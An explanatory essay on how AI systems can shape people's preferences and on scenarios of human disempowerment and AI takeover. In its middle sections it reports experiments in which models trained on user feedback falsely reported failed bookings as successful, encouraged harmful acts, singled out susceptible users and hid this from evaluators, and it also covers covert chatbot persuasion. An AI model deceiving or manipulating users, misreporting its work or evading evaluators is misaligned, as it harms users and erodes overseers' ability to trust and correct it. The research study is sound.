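An app that maximizes today's rating shows news on the first day, because 5 is more than 2. An app that maximizes the two-day total shows conspiracy videos on both days, because 12 is more than 10. It gives up 3 points on the first day and gains 5 on the second by having an audience that is easier to please. If the app went on for *n* more days after the first, changing her would pay whenever:

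5*n* > 3

The training only has to reinforce whatever raises the total. Nobody has instructed the app to spread conspiracy theories, and it doesn't need to understand that it is changing anyone. By the second day the user is delighted, so she won't complain.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of this problem. It extends the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the AI's actions can change a person's "cognitive state" (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), and the reward for an action depends on that state. In the paper's conspiracy example, a man values his first exposure to conspiracy content at −100 and each later one at 100, so the AI's total reward is zero after two steps and positive from the third.

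Carroll and colleagues consider a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching. They prove that if an AI can get a higher long-run average reward by causing the switch than by avoiding it, then causing the switch is optimal for any AI that looks far enough ahead.

Training AI systems to consider only immediate rewards might help with this problem, but it can make other kinds of influence worse. Clickbait gets attention now but gradually makes users lose trust in the system's recommendations. A system that considers only immediate rewards will recommend it, while one that also considers later rewards may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

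It is also unclear whose power this would be. In a recent preface to his book, published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes says that we attribute social power to people and groups, and not to "machines or algorithms". But he and Haglund also hold that power need not be deliberate. On that view, the company that trains the app could have power over what its users believe even if nobody there had thought about conspiracy theories, because it wanted approval and got it by influencing those beliefs.

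### Which version of the user to please

A developer who wants to avoid this has to decide whose ratings should count. That is hard because the sceptic thinks two days of news is the best plan and the believer thinks it is the worst, as the last two columns of the table show.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. Judging everything the AI does by the person's final views gives it even more reason to change those views, because doing so can also win approval for its earlier actions. In Bob's case, manipulation would be optimal even with a single step. They think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

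Judging by the person's initial views can lock people into opinions they would otherwise have outgrown, even though it seems safer. It also doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave them alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he hates it once he becomes one. An AI that serves his original ambition will motivate him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he gets.

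Another option is to allow an influence only if every version of the person that could result would consider it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's example, this rules out turning him into a conspiracy theorist, but it also rules out every other policy except doing nothing.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which influences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story but not the mathematics can make an objectionable influence seem desirable. Suppose the app shows a teenager poetry instead of conspiracy videos, and she finds it dull on the first day and loves it on the second. Every figure in the table could stay the same, but most people would think the app had been good for her. Lukes dropped his requirement of harm because of cases like this, and the developer can't avoid them by leaving interests out of the calculation.

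Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. A parent doesn't need such a theory to know that poetry is fine for a child and conspiracy theories aren't. But a parent doesn't make that choice for millions of other people's children, as the developer of a popular chatbot does.

### Training on simulated approval

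Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when models train on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The situations included therapy-like conversations, trip bookings, advice about a risky choice, and political questions.

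The models learned harmful ways of earning approval within a few rounds of training. They learned to report failed bookings as successful and, in the therapy-like conversations, to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward such encouragement, the models learned to identify those users from details in their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else.

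Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would find this much harder to recognise as manipulation.

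Most of these results aren't preference shaping in Lukes's sense. The simulated drug users already wanted encouragement, and the travellers wanted their trips until the assistant began to discourage them. The closest case is the advice about risky choices, where users hadn't made up their minds and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. That result depended on assuming that users who did the risky thing would enjoy it and then rate the model more highly, an assumption Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

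The experiment didn't support the prediction about longer horizons either. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't significantly increase harm compared with training over one or two. Williams and colleagues blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The models are now very old, and no real person took part. The experiment does show that a system can learn to exploit the people who reward it without anyone intending this, and that the people it exploits may be too few to affect an average. On standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxicity, the model trained with users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible scored no worse than before training.

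The influence was well hidden from evaluators. This is a reason to think that hidden power may last longer than visible power, because nobody tries to stop it. The finding doesn't show that hidden influence changes people more.

### What happens in real conversations

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users' feedback to reward bad behaviour. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence that real users' feedback might also reward it. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually.

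Under their unusual definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A prisoner who understood his position and acted on his own values could therefore be empowered in this sense, while a millionaire taken in by a fraud would not be. The definition suits the study of preference shaping because people can be disempowered in this way without losing any options.

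Transcripts rarely show what somebody truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for such effects. They found a severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048 per cent, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 per cent, a user seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. If there were 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have a severe potential to distort users' beliefs.

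Flattering agreement was the most common way beliefs could become distorted. Users would describe a suspicion that someone was persecuting them, Claude would confirm it emphatically, and they would return with a more elaborate version. Claude rarely invented claims outright. Users mostly brought the beliefs with them and asked for support, so it is hard to say how much Claude changed what they believed. Applying Dahl's measure of power would require knowing what they would have believed without Claude, and the transcripts can't show that.

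Sharma and colleagues studied approval using a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, probably because the evidence for this was often the users' own statements of regret.

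These ratings support Lukes's claim about silence. People who had acquired a false belief generally didn't object to it, and most of those the study identified kept believing it. A company that relied on complaints would find very few such cases.

It is less clear whether training on such ratings would make matters worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as those picked without it, so this preference model didn't favor such answers the way users seemed to, but it didn't reduce them either.

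The researchers also found that the share of rated conversations that were potentially disempowering rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have been giving ratings. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and it can't follow anyone's beliefs over time because it looks at each conversation separately.

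### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best test so far of whether hidden influence is more effective is a field experiment that did follow people over time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

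- One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A second group used the chatbot without those instructions.
- A third also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

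The researchers chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it and it comes up easily in conversations about work and money. They measured attitudes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for the side argued, if people had voted on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

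The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from no change, but the more precise measure in the first row suggests a slight effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It brought up basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never saw it do so, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page because the subject was coming up so rarely. This rarity explains only part of the result. The estimated effect on people who saw the covert arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

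The arguments were also shorter in the covert conversations, where the sentences about basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open ones. To stay unnoticed, a chatbot has to be brief and can't insist, which makes it less persuasive.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. They used it about as much as everyone else during the study, when they were being paid to use it.

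The comparison is slightly biased against covert persuasion, because people in the third group gave their opinions right after the open conversation, while those in the covert group might have last heard an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for covert persuasion within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open effect. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as a causal estimate, but it suggests that some of the covert effect had faded. The effect of open persuasion fades too, as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters and canvassers.

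Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that power is most effective when least observable, at least if "effective" means changing minds. Salvi and colleagues' study of a bookselling chatbot is further evidence against it, since fewer people chose the sponsored books when the chatbot hid its intent.

Lukes could fairly reply that he meant a slower kind of influence. His examples include national anthems, the news media and the habits of a lifetime, and a few remarks about basic income over eight weeks don't compare with growing up in a town where nobody has ever questioned the steel company. But this reply makes his claim much harder to test. If a hidden influence takes decades and the people subject to it can't report it, almost any degree of contentment is consistent with it. Velez and colleagues avoid this problem because their chatbot's instructions were hidden from the participants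 but not from the researchers. Lukes's claim would be easier to assess if he specified whom the power is hidden from.

A determined company could also do more than Velez and colleagues did. They told their chatbot to be restrained and gave it no special training in persuasion. But they picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. They expect even smaller effects on more divisive subjects, but say a small effect could matter in a close election.

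They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could regularly send it the same questions and watch for changes in its answers. This should catch a company that slants its chatbot's answers the same way for every user. It would probably miss a model like the one that Williams and colleagues trained, which behaved well with all but 2 per cent of users, unless the auditors managed to pass for users in that group.

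## When growing AI capability leaves people with less power

An AI that threatens people, sets their agenda or changes their minds has power over them, but power over people doesn't always make them worse off. A basketball coach decides who plays where and how the team trains, and the players usually end up able to do more. People can also lose most of their power to achieve their goals without anything having power over them, as when a flood cuts off a town. These cases raise the question of whether the harm from AI would lie in AI systems holding power over people or in people losing the power to shape their own lives.

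### Three kinds of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) uses Amy Allen's example of a coach to answer a quick argument that people will lose power if AI systems gain it, because whenever one party gains power another loses it. Bales thinks this confuses illegitimate power over somebody, which does leave that person disempowered, with the power to achieve goals, which one party can gain without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may get rich, and her patients will be able to do more too.

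Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Each could occur largely without the others, and the galaxy example in the table is his own.

| Kind | What it means | How it could occur alone |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over people | An AI could cut off a hospital's electricity whenever it liked, but never does |
| Incapacitation | People lose the capacity to get food and shelter, form friendships and build good lives | Machines take one region's farmland while people elsewhere still run the world |
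| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation | People keep most of Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy |

Incapacitating nearly everyone would clearly be catastrophic, because people who can't get food die. Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. In the galaxy example, people could still have a flourishing society on Earth, and Bales accepts that some readers won't call this disempowerment at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats such a loss more seriously. Alongside extinction and collapse, it lists a possible endpoint in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation. The loss counts as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Losing influence for ten years and then regaining it would not be an existential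 catastrophe, but a permanent loss could be, even if everyone was comfortable, because people could never again steer civilisation towards anything better.

Domination is less catastrophic in itself than incapacitation or disenfranchisement. It is dangerous mainly because an AI that dominates people could go on to do either to them, and they couldn't stop it.

Bales also asks what each kind would require. An AI would have a reason to control people if it needed their labour or if they might interfere with it. It would have to be strong enough to control them, but not so strong that they had nothing to offer it and posed no threat. Bales calls this the "Goldilocks zone", and he isn't sure that it exists. An AI that took the resources people live on would not need to be in this zone, because it could incapacitate them even if they were useless and harmless to it. So there are more situations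 in which AI could leave people with less power than situations in which it would have a reason to seek power over them.

Bales thinks the scope of an AI's goals matters most for large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement. A trading system with a broad goal might try to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means. One with a narrow goal might only advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, so it would have little use for resources such as the world's farmland. Bales adds in a note that a large number of modest systems could still together strip people of resources, as locusts strip a field.

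He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and have very broad goals, but that the arguments for expecting such systems are speculative. That seems a fair assessment of AI takeover, but he deliberately sets aside the possibility that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing it.

### Losing power when nobody takes it

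Jan Kulveit and colleagues described this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises their scenario as a slow drift in which institutions stop serving human interests. It goes roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most of what they do, including work, decisions, art and even companionship.
2. Employers switch to AI, so people lose their wages and their part in economic decisions.
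3. States no longer need citizens' labour, and AI runs more of the administration, so governments have less reason to look after citizens or seek their consent.
4. AI produces most of what people read and watch, and culture changes in ways that don't depend on what is good for them.
5. Each of these losses makes the others harder to resist, until people can't reverse them.

A strike shows how the third step, the crucial one, would work. Suppose a railway earns £10 million a day and its drivers can stop every train. A strike would cost the company £10 million a day, so it would probably negotiate. If machines came to drive 95 per cent of the trains, the same strike would cost £500,000 a day. The drivers would still have a legal right to strike, and nobody would have threatened or deceived them, but the company would have much less reason to negotiate.

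*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes mostly critical of the scenario, praises the point about culture. Until now, a culture has had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, or lose out to other cultures. That limit disappears once AI does the work, so a culture could become very bad for people and still flourish.

People can lose power in this scenario even if nobody wants power. On Dowding's view, only agents have power, so people would simply have lost theirs. *Power in International Politics* (Barnett and Duvall, 2005) offers a concept that fits the scenario better. It treats power as at work whenever social relations change how far actors can decide their own fate, and it allows that power can reside in structures no single actor controls. For example, an economy that no longer needs drivers leaves them less able to decide their own fate.

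*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of who holds power by defining control, roughly, as people's ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. Influence over other things isn't enough, since a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if they can't cook. On this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts what they rely on, even if no AI gains control of anything.

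People could begin to lose power before AI systems work alone. Sharma and colleagues, who looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude, expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but the people in them let the AI's judgements replace their own, important work could drift away from human values even while people are nominally still doing it.

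### Who would still own everything

One objection is that people own the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies may push wages down to the cost of running a computer, and governments can tax whatever is left.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. After automation, it produces 1,000 units, all of which go to owners. People as a group receive ten times as much income as before, and AIs receive none of it, but a worker who owned no shares now has no income.

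The objection is therefore a reason to think humanity as a whole is less likely to lose its economic power, but it does little to reassure most people. According to the notes, this is correct, and extreme concentration of power among a few humans is the more plausible danger. Whether an AI or a shareholder owns the railway may make little difference to someone with no shares, but it greatly affects the remedy, because voters know how to tax shareholders.

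*How to Count AIs* (2026) is a law paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents. In response to the worry about gradual disempowerment, it suggests redistribution, perhaps through a universal basic income, and says people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Pensioners offer some support for this reply, since most no longer do paid work and governments in many democracies still court them. But they live among workers who expect to be pensioners one day, and nobody has yet seen how elections work in a country where hardly anybody's labour matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

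The notes also raise a good question about how the people at the top could lose power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems are truthful and do what they want, they can ask whether they are about to lose control, and they have strong reasons to act on the answer. The notes put scenarios in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though that figure is only a guess.

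Defenders of the scenario answer that competition would force leaders to hand decisions over to AI. If one company lets its AI decide everything in seconds while a rival waits days for managers to approve each major decision, the first company wins, and its managers are no longer in charge. Critics reply that its owners needn't have given up anything important, since they can let an AI run the company and still collect the profits. But the owners' control isn't very secure if they have forgotten how to read the accounts and the AI chooses the auditor.

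Jedlička objects more broadly that the scenarios he examines include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how others used them. He expects movements for and against AI to form, and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could by itself cause major upheavals. The notes similarly suggest that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

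This is a strong objection to treating the drift as inevitable. However, people need leverage to resist, and in this scenario they are losing it. The railway's drivers could get a great deal by striking when machines drive 5 per cent of the trains, but very little when machines drive 95 per cent. Having plenty of time therefore helps the drivers only if they act early.

The scenario also seems to require AI systems that serve people rather badly but aren't misaligned enough to seize power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this situation is unlikely to last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems would make progress if they were reasonably well aligned, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI systems that seek power.

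In the most persuasive version in the notes, about 20 leading AI companies sell products that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People come to think it is fine for an AI to spend some resources on its own projects. Those who object use AI less, fall behind and become a shrinking minority. The human share of wealth falls because people give it away, but it is much less clear whether they would give away nearly all of it.

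### Depending on a kind master

People may have a complaint about an AI with great power over them even if it treats them well. The political philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom requires more than an absence of interference. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start at any time and nothing would stop him. Pettit calls this unchecked power to interfere domination, and he thinks it is an injury even if the master never uses it. The slave still has to watch the master's moods and is treated well only as long as the master allows it.

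Bales uses the word mainly for power that AI systems actively exercise. He says little about unused power because he thinks it would clearly exist if very capable AI systems controlled armies and economies. He cites Robert Sparrow, who argues in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* that people should want to avoid even unused power of this kind. Levinstein and Rushing similarly say that if an AI controlled enough of the resources people need, human existence would continue "only at its pleasure". They add that potential control is weaker than actual control. Someone who could become king of the world but declines is less powerful than a reigning king, because he would need more effort to direct the world's resources.

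In Pettit's sense, an AI with sole control of a hospital's electricity dominates the hospital even if it never makes a threat. Giving the hospital its own generator would change that even if the AI's wishes stayed the same, but a promise from the AI wouldn't, because the AI could break it. Bales mentions that AI systems might set up institutions to limit one another's power over people. This would protect people from any single AI, but people would still depend on the systems that ran the institutions unless they could enforce the limits themselves.

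One objection to Pettit's account of domination is that it covers too much. Any ten of your neighbours could overpower you together, so it seems that your neighbours always dominate you. The usual answer is that the law would punish them, and that ten people rarely agree on a plan like that. Both obstacles may be weaker for AI. Thousands of copies of one model could coordinate much more easily than ten neighbours, and the police might be relying on the same model.

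### Luck and power

People can get nearly everything they want without having much power, for example if they live under a kind master. Lukes and Haglund describe how Brian Barry separates power from luck. For Barry, luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability. Power depends on how wide a range of opposition you could overcome. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

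Suppose the people of a town want a bridge. The table gives their chances under three arrangements.

| Who decides | If they do nothing | If they campaign | If they campaign and the decider is against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elected council | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A benevolent AI that nobody can overrule | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A benevolent AI that a public vote can overrule | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

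The first column of numbers shows the townspeople's luck, which is much better with either AI than with the council. Their decisiveness is the difference between the first two columns. It is 0.30 with the council but only 0.02 with the second AI, which they can overrule, because campaigning can't add much to a 95 per cent chance. The low figure doesn't mean that the second AI has left them weak. This is why Barry looks at unfavourable cases, which are shown in the last column. By that measure, the people have as much power with the second AI as with the council, and none with the first AI.

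Dowding's later definition is similar. He measures a person's power by varying what other people want while keeping everything else the same, so someone who merely agrees with an AI about a reservoir counts as lucky rather than powerful.

Dowding also thinks luck can be systematic, as when governments protect capitalists' interests without being asked, which they often do. Lukes and Haglund object that "luck" explains nothing here, because capitalists' good position looks like an accident only if one ignores the laws and political choices that created and maintain it.

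Their objection matters for AI because developers would have trained a benevolent AI to want what people want, and they would have exercised power in doing so. But power over how the AI turned out is different from power over what it does now. A woman may have raised her son to be generous, but if he now controls all her money and he changes, having raised him well won't help her. The developers still have power if they can retrain the AI. Everyone else is just lucky that the developers had good intentions and the skill to carry them out.

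### Whether well-being matters more

Someone with a good life may not care much whether it counts as luck. People already let surgeons and pilots make decisions for them, and usually benefit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that aligned AI could be better in every respect, and that refusing to hand over control to it might be a grave mistake. It compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

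Losing control isn't always bad. Bales observes that a cruel dictator losing control is quite different from a democracy losing it. He also suggests that if AI systems had moral status and outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. It wouldn't follow that people ought to create such a society.

The case for handing decisions to an AI is much stronger if people can take them back. Suppose life is worth 80 when people govern themselves, 100 under an AI that governs well and 0 under one that goes wrong, and let *e* be the probability that the AI goes wrong.

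| Arrangement | Expected value | If *e* is 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| People govern themselves | 80 | 80 |
| People hand over for good | 100(1 − *e*) | 95 |
| People hand over but can take control back | 100(1 − *e*) + 80*e* | 99 |

Handing over control permanently beats self-government whenever *e* is below 20 per cent, so its advocates have a point. But being able to take control back adds another 80*e* units of value, or 4 units in the last column. That ability may also do harm, because people might use it by mistake or slow the AI down. Someone who thinks of humanity as a ten-year-old will expect the harm to exceed 4 units.

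The handover is permanent, so *e* has to cover all future time. If the AI has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong in any decade, it has about a 10 per cent chance over a century and a 63 per cent chance over a thousand years. The calculation counts only well-being, so even people who see no value in power for its own sake have a reason to keep some.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box", as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that, according to the Axios story, some people inside Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. The Straits Times reported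 in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, on the other side of the debate, had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei accused rival chief executives of dealing in slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

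All four men therefore rejected a handover, at least in public. Amodei's statement is close to Pettit's view, because he treats self-determination as something that good results can't replace. Some people argue that well-being matters more, but none of these executives chose to defend that view.

Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which carries Axios's follow-up story, quotes him as calling more independence for AI "clearly desirable in many cases", such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. But he thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

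The distinction is useful, but it doesn't address gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence one task at a time without anyone handing over the government. Amodei's exceptions suggest that he sees the problem, since replacing workers and developing AI are both tasks. Calls to keep humans in charge also leave open which humans. If the heads of five AI companies ran the world, humans would still be in charge, but nearly everybody else would have lost their say.

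### A test for harmless growth

Most gains in AI capability don't threaten anyone, so it would help to have a way of picking out those that might. Three questions cover most of the dangers described so far:

- Does the gain shrink anyone's option set?
- Can the people it affects refuse it or reverse it?
- Does it widen the gap between what AI systems, or the people who run them, could do against others and what those others could do in return?

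A gain is benign if the answers to the three questions are no, yes and no. The first question identifies cases such as an AI taking farmland. The second identifies arrangements that suit people only while circumstances stay favorable. The third identifies cases like that of a kind master, who takes nothing away and never interferes, although he could.

If a gain in AI capability leaves people with less power, that is a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't prove that the gain is harmful. A new bridge may put a ferry out of business, which takes away an option from people who liked the ferry, but most towns would still build the bridge.

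**Proofs in mathematics.** In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, as it reported that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Mathematicians can now use the result, and the only option anyone has lost is being first to prove it, which affects some careers but matters to few other people. Nobody can undo the proof, but anyone can ignore it or use Lean to check it instead of trusting the AI. The theorem also gives OpenAI no new means of acting against anybody, so the proof passes.

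On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the safeguards. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample.

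The pilot gives patients another option, and they can still see a doctor instead. Utah can end it. An AI that can prescribe only a few acne creams could do very little against anyone. The pilot therefore passes too, though Utah's ability to end it in time depends on people noticing mistakes. Suppose the AI gets 1 per cent of prescriptions wrong and doctors check 50 a week. They have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing a mistake in a given week and an 87 per cent chance over four weeks. That is probably good enough for acne, but it wouldn't be for chemotherapy.

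In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact number warrants some caution, but the rise is very steep.

This doesn't directly reduce anyone's options. Anthropic's staff can still do the research themselves, for now, and the company can take work away from Claude if it wants to. But if Claude speeds up the development of more capable models, everyone else will have to live with those models, and they can't refuse or reverse the research. A competitor that slowed down might fall behind. The third answer is also worrying, because this research increases capability, which widens the gap between Anthropic and the public, and perhaps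 eventually between AI systems and everybody. So the case passes the first question, passes the second only for Anthropic, and fails the third unless outsiders gain some way to check what the company does.

### Passing at one level and failing at another

The three cases draw on much the same general ability to reason through a long problem. They get different results partly because the test depends on what that ability is used for.

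| Where AI uses the ability | The particular use | The same ability used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Everyone gets a new theorem | Whoever has the best AI may also be best at finding flaws in the software that others depend on |
| Prescribing | Patients can still see a doctor | Few doctors may be left who can treat patients without AI |
| AI research | Staff can reject Claude's work | People outside the company face stronger AI that they had no say in |

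Chin and colleagues say that control exists at different levels and is always relative to somebody. A person can lose control at a low level without losing it at a higher one. For example, a manager who lets an AI arrange the staff rota can still run the company well, and may run it better.

Decisions that are each easy to reverse when they are made can be hard to reverse together. Suppose a region has ten hospitals, each with radiologists who read its scans. One hospital switches to an AI and lets its radiologists go. If the AI disappoints, the hospital can hire replacements from the other nine. The other hospitals reason the same way and switch too. Now there are no radiologists to hire, and training new ones takes years.

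Power over hospitals can grow as more of them rely on the same AI. An AI that reads scans for one hospital could do limited harm by refusing to work. If all ten hospitals in a region use the same model, its developer can stop every scan there, or change how the model reads them, with a single update. No hospital agreed to give anyone that much power, and none can take it away alone. The health authority could reduce that power, for instance by paying two hospitals to keep their radiologists, but it would have to act before the last radiologists retired.
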